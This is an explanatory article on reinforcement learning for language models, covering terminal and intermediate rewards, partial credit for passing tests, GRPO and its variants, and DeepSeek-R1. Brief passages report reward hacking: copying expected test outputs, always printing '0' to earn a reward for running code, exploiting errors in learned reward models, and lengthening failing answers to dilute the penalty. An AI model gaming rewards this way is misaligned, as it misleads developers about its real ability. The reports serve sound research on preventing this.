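# Final rewards and intermediate feedback in reinforcement learning for language models

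## How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that can already write fluent text, mostly to make them better at mathematics, programming and tasks that involve tools such as a web browser. The score can be a single number given for the result at the end of the work, called a terminal reward. Most real tasks also produce information along the way, such as test results, error messages or a mark for one step, and training can use this intermediate feedback too. How much it helps depends on how the training algorithm turns a score into a change in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which text it produces.

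### Tokens, rollouts and turns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the text that sets the task), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The policy gives a probability distribution over the next token, given the text so far. Each token is an action, and its only immediate effect is to make the text one token longer (*DéjàQ*, 2026). Tokens are sampled at random from this distribution, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Training depends on this variation, because if every run gave the same answer, the algorithm would have nothing to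 compare it with.

A rollout is one sampled run of the policy on a task, from the prompt to the end. On a mathematics problem, it is usually one long response. On other tasks, the policy works with an environment, such as a program that runs code or a website, and the rollout alternates between the policy's responses and the environment's replies. A turn is one full response and the environment's reply to it, or just the response if the rollout ends there. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs each response with the environment text before it, which leaves the number of turns the same. The policy reads the environment's tokens but did not choose them, so training code normally leaves them out of the update.

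Rollouts vary greatly in length. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition for school students. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, rollouts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

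### A task with three attempts

In one small programming task, a program receives two whole numbers, *l* and *r*, and must find the largest remainder that *a* divided by *b* can leave, where *a* and *b* both lie between *l* and *r* and *a* is at least as large as *b*. For 8 and 26 the answer is 12, because 26 divided by 14 leaves 12. The numbers can go up to a billion. The policy may submit up to three programs, and after each failure it sees what went wrong.

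- **Turn 1.** The program tries every divisor from zero upward. It stops at once with a division-by-zero error.
- **Turn 2.** The program tries every divisor from *l* to *r*. The method is correct, but for large inputs it exceeds the time limit.
- **Turn 3.** The program computes the best divisor directly: half of *r*, rounded down, plus one, or *l* if that is larger. It passes every test.

This run is real except for the crash. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes it as an example of what a 70-billion-parameter model did after being trained to use test results. In the original run, the first program ran but printed 13 instead of the correct answer, 12. The slow program would have taken about two minutes on one line of the test input, while the default limit was ten seconds per test.

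All three programs belong to a single rollout of three turns. The feedback after a crash can be quite specific. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a message from the paper's own coding environment that gives the type of error ("ZeroDivisionError: division by zero"), the line where it occurred and the input that caused it.

### Rewards that a program can check

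In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chatbots, the score for an answer comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on training open language models, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. It called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that is still used. For mathematics, the function compares the final answer with a known one. For code, it runs unit tests, small checks that give a program an input and compare its output with the expected output.

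*ReSyn* (2026) uses a simple form of the training loop. The policy samples several solutions to a question, a verifier returns 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each incorrect one, and the update makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the next question.

A fixed check has an advantage over a learned scorer, which only approximates what people want and has errors that a policy can learn to exploit. But fixed checks work for fewer tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, acknowledges that they can't judge open-ended helpfulness and leaves that task to reward models.

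When a program runs but prints a wrong answer, as the first program did in the original run of the remainder task, the environment's reply includes the expected output. A policy could copy such outputs into its next program, which would then pass the tests without computing anything. To prevent this, Gehring and colleagues use two sets of tests. Public tests run after every attempt, and the policy sees their results. Private tests, which the policy never sees, run only once, when a program has passed all the public tests or the third attempt is over. The reward is 1 if the final program passes both sets and −1 if it fails any test. The split also saves computation, since a full set of tests can take a long time to run. The competition problems that Gehring and colleagues used for evaluation had between one and seven public tests each, with a median of one.

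Papers use the terms "public tests" and "private tests" differently. Hübotter and colleagues use public tests to score the policy during training and private tests to measure how good it has become. Gehring and colleagues distinguish the two by what the policy may see while it works, which is the distinction that matters for repeated attempts.

### From a score to new weights

Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over all the rollouts the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. To do this, the algorithm needs the gradient, the direction of change in the model's weights that raises this average fastest. It can't find the gradient by differentiating through the source of the reward, such as a test runner or a website.

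The weights affect how probable a given rollout is, but not its reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected reward is an average over rollouts of the reward times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. Sampling rollouts gives an estimate of this average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) then splits the log-probability into one term for each token the policy chose, plus terms for how the environment behaved. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so their gradient is zero and only the terms for the policy's tokens contribute.

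This is the policy gradient. Ronald Williams published the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. In the form that nearly all current methods share, it fits on one line:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token that the policy sampled at position $t$, $s_t$ is the text before it, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The update changes the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to its advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the token turned out than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, a negative one makes it less likely, and one of larger magnitude changes the probability more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given examples. In reinforcement learning, the examples are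 the policy's own outputs, weighted by how well they turned out.

### Why the update subtracts a baseline

The simplest advantage would be the reward itself, but practitioners subtract a baseline from it, ideally the policy's expected reward on that prompt. This does not bias the policy gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the action the policy sampled.

Suppose every possible next token earned the same bonus, whatever it was. There would be no reason to prefer any of them. Each draw would still push up the token it happened to land on, but the probabilities must add up to one, so a push up for one token is a push down for the rest, and over many draws these pushes cancel exactly. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) puts the same point in terms of calculus: the gradient of a constant is zero. For a baseline $b$,

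$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

If $b$ changed with the sampled token, we could not move it outside the sum, and the cancellation would fail. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Shrinking the Variance* that, for whole answers by a language model, the estimate likewise stays correct on average as long as the baseline for each answer is independent of that answer.

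Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the estimated update less noisy without changing its average. For example, suppose a policy answers a yes-or-no question correctly a quarter of the time, a single weight shifts probability between the two answers, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a baseline, a correct sample pushes the weight by 0.75 and a wrong one doesn't move it, so the average push is 0.1875, with a variance of about 0.105. With the expected reward, 0.25, as the baseline, a correct sample pushes the weight by 0.5625. A wrong sample now has a negative advantage, so it pushes the weight by 0.0625 in the same direction, away from the wrong answer. The average push is still 0.1875, but the variance falls to about 0.047, so fewer samples are needed for an equally reliable estimate.

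Subtracting a baseline is guaranteed to preserve the average gradient, but it can increase the variance. In this small example, subtracting the expected reward would do so if the policy were right nine times out of ten. Zeng and colleagues explain that the baseline with the least variance also depends on the size of the gradient each answer produces, which takes a lot of computation to find. The expected reward usually works well instead and has become the standard substitute.

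The expected reward is unknown, so every method has to estimate it. Group-relative methods average the rewards of several rollouts on the same prompt, while critic-based methods train a second model to predict the reward.

### Clipping the update

Sampling rollouts from a large model is slow, so training code often takes several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the one that produced the batch, and further steps on the old data can change it far too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for robot control and video games. PPO limits this change with a technique that group-relative and critic-based methods both use.

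PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. Once this ratio moves past a set limit in the direction the advantage favors, the token adds nothing more to the update. In a common setting, this happens above 1.2 for a positive advantage and below 0.8 for a negative one.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint, though the negative score was due in large part to a collapse in performance on one task. Many set-ups also penalize the policy for drifting away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that training on verifiable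 rewards often omits this penalty.

### Credit assignment

The one-line update uses an advantage for each token, but a terminal reward is one number for the whole rollout. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens, steps or turns caused the final result. Zhang points out that in a rollout with several turns, this means identifying both which turn mattered and which tokens mattered within it.

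The remainder task shows what happens when every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose that a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the policy solves the task in one rollout out of four. The baseline is then 0.25, and the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75. The update raises the probability of the formula that solved the problem, but also of the loop that was too slow and the line that divided by zero. In a failed rollout, the update lowers the probability of good and bad lines alike.

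These errors are not permanent. If dividing by zero wastes a turn and so makes success less likely, the faulty line will appear more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones, and over enough rollouts the pushes against it will outweigh the pushes in its favor. The policy gradient is still correct on average, but the correction takes many rollouts, and the longer the rollout, the more irrelevant tokens share each reward. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call on the third turn of a long task leads to the same penalty for dozens of correct actions after it.

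## What counts as final and as intermediate feedback

The rollout on the remainder task produced a final result and two error messages, one for the division by zero and one for the time limit. Training methods can use such messages in several ways, and the usual labels for these methods often don't make clear which.

### Definitions

A terminal reward is a single number that arrives once, when the rollout ends. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as a reward for every token that is zero almost everywhere:

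$$r_{t,i} = \begin{cases} R(\tau) & \text{if } t = T \text{ and } i = L_T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{t,i}$ is the reward for token $i$ of turn $t$, $T$ is the last turn, $L_T$ is the position of its last token, and $R(\tau)$ is the score for the whole rollout $\tau$. Earlier tokens have no reward of their own, but their advantages still depend on the final score. The definition restricts only when the reward is given, so a terminal reward can be 0 or 1, −1 or 1, or anything in between.

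An intermediate reward is a number for one step or turn that counts toward the total that training maximizes. Intermediate feedback is a broader term for any information about the policy's work, whether a number or text, that arrives before the rollout ends or adds to the information in the terminal reward. For example, if a program fails in a single-turn rollout and the environment returns a reward of 0 with an error message, the message is intermediate feedback because it contains information that the reward doesn't, even though it arrives no earlier.

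Hübotter and colleagues draw a different line, based on content. They contrast learning from a scalar, meaning one number per attempt, with what they call reinforcement learning with rich feedback, in which the learner receives text about the state its attempt led to. A scalar can show that an attempt failed, while text can also show what went wrong. Either kind can arrive during a rollout or at its end:

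| | One number | Text |
|---|---|---|
| During the rollout | A penalty for an invalid program | "Division by zero", with the line and the input |
| At the end | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | A judge's critique of the finished answer |

### Four uses of one error message

Training can score the rollout only on whether its final program passes every test. The third program does, so the rollout receives a 1 despite the crash in turn 1 and the timeout. If the last program had crashed, the rollout would have received a 0, the same as for a timeout or a wrong answer.

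A developer can also turn the crash into a score for the turn in which it happened. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) has a suitable scale: 0 for code that does not parse, 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, 0.6 if it also prints something, and between 0.6 and 1 in proportion to the tests passed. The program that divides by zero would score 0.2. If the slow program passed half of its tests, it would score 0.8, and the last program would score 1. The developer must then decide how to combine the scores. Adding them gives 2.0, twice what the policy would earn by solving the task at the first attempt and stopping. Any program that parses and then crashes scores 0.2, so the score does not identify the division by zero or the faulty line.

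The environment can show the error message to the policy as text before turn 2. The policy can then use the error type, the line and the failing input to avoid dividing by zero in its second program. This requires no change to the weights, so it also works after training, as long as something runs the code.

Finally, the message can supply a training target. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a policy to predict the feedback on its own answer. In this example, the policy would learn to predict "division by zero" from the first program. Hübotter and colleagues use self-distillation: the model recomputes the probability of each token in its failed program with the error message in its context. Training then moves the model's predictions without the message closer to these probabilities. Ideally, this makes the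 loop's starting value of zero less likely and barely changes the probabilities of the correct parts of the program.

### Why "outcome-only" can mislead

Standard software already separates these uses. Gymnasium's *Env* page documents a common interface between learning algorithms and environments. After each action, the environment's output includes an observation, a reward and diagnostic data called "info", which can contain "variables that are hidden from observations". A developer can therefore put an error message in the observation, convert it into a reward, store it for another part of the training code, or do all three.

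Published systems combine the uses in different ways. Ren and colleagues train agents that read the environment's reply after every turn but earn a reward only on the last token of the rollout. A process reward model, by contrast, can score each step of a solution without the policy reading the scores. Feedback can also shape the update without entering the reward. In *What and When to Distill*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) train agents in a simulated household and a simulated online shop. In their main update, the reward for the finished task determines whether an action becomes more or less likely, and the environment's reply to that action adjusts only the size of the change.

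"Outcome-only" therefore describes the reward and doesn't necessarily describe what the model sees. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains an agent that talks to a simulated user and uses tools. Its "outcome-only" control reads the same dialogue as the full method, including every reply from the user. The two differ in how they assign credit. The control gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, based on a check of the final database, while the full method adds credit based on how the user reacted. The comparison can measure what the reactions add to credit assignment, but not how much the agent gains from reading them, because both versions read them.

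Showing feedback to the policy also does not ensure that the policy learns from it in a lasting way. Song and colleagues separate two objectives:

$$J_{\text{multi}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h} r_h\Big], \qquad J_{\text{single}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_0, y_0)\big]$$

The multi-turn objective is the expected sum of the rewards $r_h$ for all attempts in a rollout. The single-turn objective is the expected reward for the first response $y_0$ to the original prompt $x_0$, which for right-or-wrong tasks is first-attempt accuracy. A policy can raise the sum by getting better at correcting failed attempts while still failing just as often on its first attempt. Song and colleagues point out that the multi-turn objective would remain well defined even if meaningless tokens replaced the feedback.

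A policy's reliance on intermediate feedback matters less if that feedback is still available when people use the model. Song and colleagues note that the results of running code often are available then, while most human feedback is not. A policy that needs to see a crash before it can fix its program is still useful inside a coding tool that runs programs, but one that writes a good essay only after a teacher's critique is much less useful to someone who wants the essay straight away.

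### What "discarding" feedback can mean

Researchers who object that a method discards intermediate feedback may have any of four things in mind. For the crash in turn 1, they would look like this:

| Sense of "discarding" | What happens to the crash message |
|---|---|
| Never collecting it | The test program records a failure and saves no message. |
| Hiding it from the model | A log contains the message, but the policy writes its next program without it. |
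| Leaving it out of the reward | The policy may read the message, but the crash earns no number of its own. |
| Leaving it out of the update | The message sets neither the advantage nor the training target of any token. |

A developer can make these choices independently, with two exceptions. The developer must collect a message before showing it, scoring it or training on it, and anything that counts in the reward affects the update through the advantage. A message that isn't used directly in the update still influences training indirectly if the policy receives it as input, because training then adjusts the probabilities of the next program's tokens in a context that includes the message.

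The distinction between the reward and the update matters because problems with each need different remedies. Hübotter and colleagues object that common methods update on only one scalar per attempt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, object that a pass-or-fail reward collapses the results of many tests into one signal. Scoring each test separately would address the second objection but not the first, because the update would still not use the line number or the failing input.

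### Partial credit for tests passed

A program that passes nine tests out of ten earns nothing under a pass-or-fail reward. The obvious alternative is to reward the fraction passed. If a problem has $K$ tests and $s_k$ is 1 when the program passes test $k$ and 0 when it fails, the two rewards are

$$R_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k, \qquad R_{\text{binary}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R_{\text{pass}} = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

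The fraction is still a terminal reward, despite its finer scale, if the policy receives it once, for a finished program. If the policy makes several attempts and receives a fraction for each, those fractions are intermediate rewards.

Partial credit makes informative comparisons more common, but it does not reliably produce models that program better. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters with a binary reward and with the fraction of tests passed, keeping all other settings the same. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 46.4% of test problems with a single program under the binary reward and 44.2% under the fraction. For one of the larger models, the fraction sped up early learning under one of two algorithms, but the final scores were nearly equal, at 40.6% for the binary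 reward and 40.9% for the fraction. When that model could sample 16 programs per problem, it solved 57.6% of problems under the binary reward and 55.6% under the fraction.

The likely reason is that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. In the remainder task, the slow program from turn 2 passes every test with small numbers, but making it fast enough requires a different method. A program that uses the formula from turn 3 but leaves out "plus one" fails almost every test in which *l* is at most half of *r*. For 8 and 26, it divides by 13 and prints 0 instead of 12. One small edit would make this program fully correct, but partial credit could rank it far below the slow one.

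Li and colleagues looked for such reversals in 392 tasks that the policy had not fully solved. They had another language model sort the failed programs into near misses and dead ends, such as programs that used an inefficient method. In 318 tasks the policy had produced both kinds, and in 116 of those the best-scoring dead end passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. The labels depend on a model's judgment, so the exact share is uncertain. In a separate measurement that did not use the labels, a small update based on partial credit alone barely changed the probability of a known correct solution, because the effects of different failed programs largely canceled out.

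Wang and colleagues point out another problem: most tests are easy. For about half of the problems in one training set, their 8-billion-parameter model already passed over 90% of the tests more than four times out of five. A program can then beat the average by passing a few more easy tests, without progress on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tests that few programs pass and less to tests that resemble many others in difficulty. They score every attempt this way and add a terminal reward for passing every test.

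With up to four attempts on problems from the competition site Codeforces, the full method solved 40.4%, compared with 31.6% for a binary terminal reward. Rewarding each attempt with the plain fraction alone gave 29.4%. Part of the full method's gain comes from its terminal reward, which also favors solutions that take fewer attempts. Without the scores for individual attempts, the method solved 34.7%, so the weighted partial credit accounts for 5.7 of the 8.8 points gained. Adding the plain fraction to the same terminal reward gave 35.8%, a gain of 1.1 points. So partial credit can help, but in these experiments most of its benefit came from the weighting.

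Rewarding a program merely for running can do harm. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a model a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but printed a wrong answer. The model learned to get this reward by writing programs that ignored the problem, for instance by always printing "0".

### Borderline cases

Gehring and colleagues describe their reward as binary and based on the final program, but their formula also subtracts 0.2 for a response that does not contain valid code. They added this penalty after early experiments in which the policy wrote invalid code before its final attempt. The penalty is an intermediate reward, so their method does not reward only the outcome, although the final tests have the largest effect on the total reward.

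A system with a terminal reward and a critic is still outcome-only. The critic predicts the terminal reward partway through a rollout, but training uses this prediction only to compute advantages and doesn't add it to the total to be maximized. The prediction also adds no new information about the work, because the critic typically reads the same text as the policy and learned to predict from the rewards of earlier rollouts. This is why Hübotter and colleagues see the same scalar bottleneck in methods with critics. Zhang classes critics, process reward models and judges as proxies unless someone has checked them against what happens when the rollout continues. A process reward model's scores still count as intermediate rewards when training adds them to the total.

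If a judge returns only a grade for a finished answer, that grade is a terminal reward. A written critique counts as intermediate feedback because it contains more than a grade, even though the answer is complete. If the policy then revises its answer, the critique falls in the middle of a longer rollout. Text is not always more informative than a number, though. In one experiment, Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, which contains no more information than a 0 or a 1.

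**A model checking its own work.** When a policy rereads its program and writes "this might divide by zero", those words are its own tokens, and training changes their probability as it does for any other tokens the policy writes. If the policy instead runs the program through a tool, the tool's output comes from the environment and is intermediate feedback. A developer can also have the policy grade its own answer and use the grade as a reward. That reward is terminal or intermediate depending on when it arrives, and it is only as reliable as the policy's judgment.

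## Final rewards compared within a group of answers

If a program can check the finished answer, developers can train a model without intermediate feedback. The model answers the same question several times, the program scores each answer, and the update favors answers that score above the group's average. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on verifiable reasoning tasks. In its simplest use, each rollout, or attempt at the question, is a single response.

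### How GRPO works

1. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and 8 or 16 are now common choices.
2. A checker or a reward model gives each answer $i$ a reward $R_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, $\mu$.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Some versions skip this step.
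5. Every token of the answer gets the result as its advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ of answer } i$$

The update then changes the probability of each token as in PPO, with the same clipping.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one problem and two of them pass every test. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

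| | Each of the 2 passing answers | Each of the 6 failing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| After subtracting the mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| After dividing by 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so each answer with the rarer result gets an advantage further from zero. If six programs had passed, each success would have had an advantage of +0.25 and each failure −0.75, before the division. An answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is why developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods.

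### Leave-one-out baselines

The group mean includes each answer's own reward, so it seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer it applies to. A leave-one-out baseline avoids this by averaging only the other answers' rewards. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) proposed this baseline for language models as RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out.

In the example, one of the seven other programs passed from the point of view of a passing program, so its baseline is 1/7 and its advantage is 0.857. For a failing program the baseline is 2/7 and the advantage is −0.286. Both numbers are exactly 8/7 of the undivided GRPO advantages. This holds for any rewards. If $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline, the rewards in the group add up to $R_i + (G-1)b_i$, and dividing by $G$ gives the mean, so

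$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

Including the answer in its own baseline therefore only shrinks the update by a constant factor, and a slightly larger step size makes up for it.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

The division has a larger effect, because $\sigma$ differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose $k$ of $G$ answers pass. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the passing answers and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the failing ones. Adding up the advantages gives

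$$\text{without division: } \sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) \qquad \text{with division: } \sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-) \qquad \text{where } \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Both versions move the policy toward its passing answers and away from its failing ones, but they weight prompts differently. In a group of eight, an even split has 2.3 times the weight of a 7–1 split without the division, and only 1.5 times with it. The division therefore gives relatively more weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves out the division.

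Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a rare success or failure a large advantage. A lone success among eight answers gets 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an even split. *What Broke & Why* warns that this makes prompts where almost all answers pass or almost all fail dominate training. But the whole group's update is still largest for an even split, provided that passing and failing answers differ by a similar amount in each group.

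The extra weight is not necessarily harmful. Bay and Yearick explain that, with large groups, dividing by $\sigma$ changes what training maximizes from the average success rate $p$ to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises fastest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. They simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with one adjustable number per prompt in place of a language model. After 150 steps, the success rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts was 99% with the division and 88% without it. Part of this gap may come from larger steps, because $\sigma$ is at most 0.5 for pass-or-fail rewards, so dividing by it at least doubles every update.

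### Long answers

The original GRPO also averages the update over the tokens of each answer, which affects how long answers become. If two failing programs have the same advantage of −0.25, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, each token of the longer program gets a tenth of the penalty. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty per token for failing by writing more. Among correct answers, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token.

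Dr. GRPO removes this averaging too, by dividing by a constant instead of the answer's length. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. All five open-source PPO programs they examined had the same problem, because they also divided by the answer's length.

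*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages over all the tokens in the group together, so a token counts the same in a short answer as in a long one. Answers that run into the length limit count as failures by default, even if their reasoning was sound but unfinished. DAPO instead applies a penalty that grows gradually as an answer approaches the limit.

DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from the usual 1.2 to 1.28, leaving the lower limit at 0.8. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it stops contributing to the update, while a token at 90% has no effective limit. A policy explores by sampling unlikely tokens, and if it stops exploring, its answers become nearly identical and leave nothing to compare.

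A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30% on the 2024 AIME competition. The changes to length and clipping raised this to 42%, and resampling prompts that gave no signal raised it to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting model with twice as many training steps. *DAPO* added the changes one at a time, in only one order, so the eight-point gain from resampling might have been larger or smaller without the others.

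### Groups that give no signal

If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The policy learns nothing from the group. Suppose it solves a problem with probability $p$ and samples its answers independently. All $G$ answers pass with probability $p^G$, and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The two cases can't happen together, so

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

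For $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, this is $0.95^8$ plus a negligible amount, or about 66%. The result is the same for a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time.

| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with data on how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of 8, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. Llama had solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its attempts and 7.2% in all of them. Bay and Yearick assume that these problems would give no signal at any group size. This is too pessimistic for some of them, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will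 fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

The share of groups whose answers all receive the same reward grows during training as the policy learns to solve more problems. These groups waste the computation used on their answers and leave fewer useful groups in each batch, which makes the update noisier. The problem arises mainly with pass-or-fail rewards, since a learned reward model, such as the one in *DeepSeekMath*, rarely gives two answers exactly the same score.

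**Filtering prompts.** Developers can run the policy on all the problems before training and drop those it always or never solves. This takes little compute, but the selection goes out of date as the policy changes. A problem that the policy solved half the time at the start may give no signal a few thousand steps later, and the policy may by then be able to solve some of the problems that were dropped as too hard.

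**Resampling.** DAPO keeps sampling prompts, discarding groups whose answers all pass or all fail, until the batch is full. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that this takes more computation because the policy has to write more answers. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it had to write 3.5 times as many. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, since the time for each batch depends mostly on its few longest answers. Its own run reached the same accuracy sooner with resampling. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that a later version of the procedure improved training efficiency by 52.91% over DAPO's.

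**Larger groups.** More answers per prompt make a mixed group more likely, but the number needed depends on difficulty. Bay and Yearick calculate how many answers it takes to get 95% of the average update that an unlimited group would produce. It takes 11 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 69 for one that it solves 5% of the time. Using the same group size for every prompt therefore generates too many answers for problems of medium difficulty and too few for hard ones.

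None of these remedies helps with a problem that the policy never solves. Its failed programs may differ greatly in quality, and each may come with its own error message, but they all get the same reward, so the update doesn't reflect these differences.

### The case for final rewards

Training on final rewards alone is practical because developers can score millions of attempts at little cost with a list of known answers or a set of tests, and nobody has to label individual reasoning steps. The results are also hard to dispute, since a number either matches the known answer or doesn't. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies can exploit the errors in those models.

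They also wanted the model to find its own way of reasoning. Human-written solutions often leave out the writer's checking and reconsidering, so a model that imitates them may never learn to do either. With a final reward, the model gets credit for any reasoning that leads to the right answer.

GRPO also needs less memory than PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO can require four models at once: the policy, a frozen copy to measure how far it has drifted, a reward model and a critic. The critic is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO removes the critic, a fixed checker replaces the reward model, and developers can also remove the frozen copy if they drop the penalty for drifting. Guo and colleagues add that the critic's task is especially hard in long reasoning because the policy may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. In their comparison on a smaller model,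 PPO nearly matched GRPO, but only after they tuned the setting that controls how far PPO relies on the critic's predictions.

A long-standing worry about this approach is that relying on the final result without a critic makes updates very noisy. In older work with randomly initialized models, training often failed. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model starts in a much better position because it already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each point. They tested this on learning from human preferences, using dialogue and summarization tasks. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO in every comparison, by between 3.2% and 20.3% in win rate, and leave-one-out baselines also did better than PPO. The answers in these tests were far shorter than the reasoning that models now produce on hard mathematics, so noise may still be a problem there.

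Some tasks also lack a practical checker, or have one that is slow to run. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. They also made little use of reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took so long that it slowed training.

### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known demonstration of final rewards is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained with GRPO from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had learned only to continue text. Developers normally use example answers to teach a base model to follow instructions before they begin reinforcement learning, but Guo and colleagues skipped that stage.

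The reward gave equal weight to a correct result, which a program checked, and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. It did not depend on the content of the reasoning. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the model answered each question several times and only its most common answer counted. Answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens, so part of the improvement depended on allowing longer answers.

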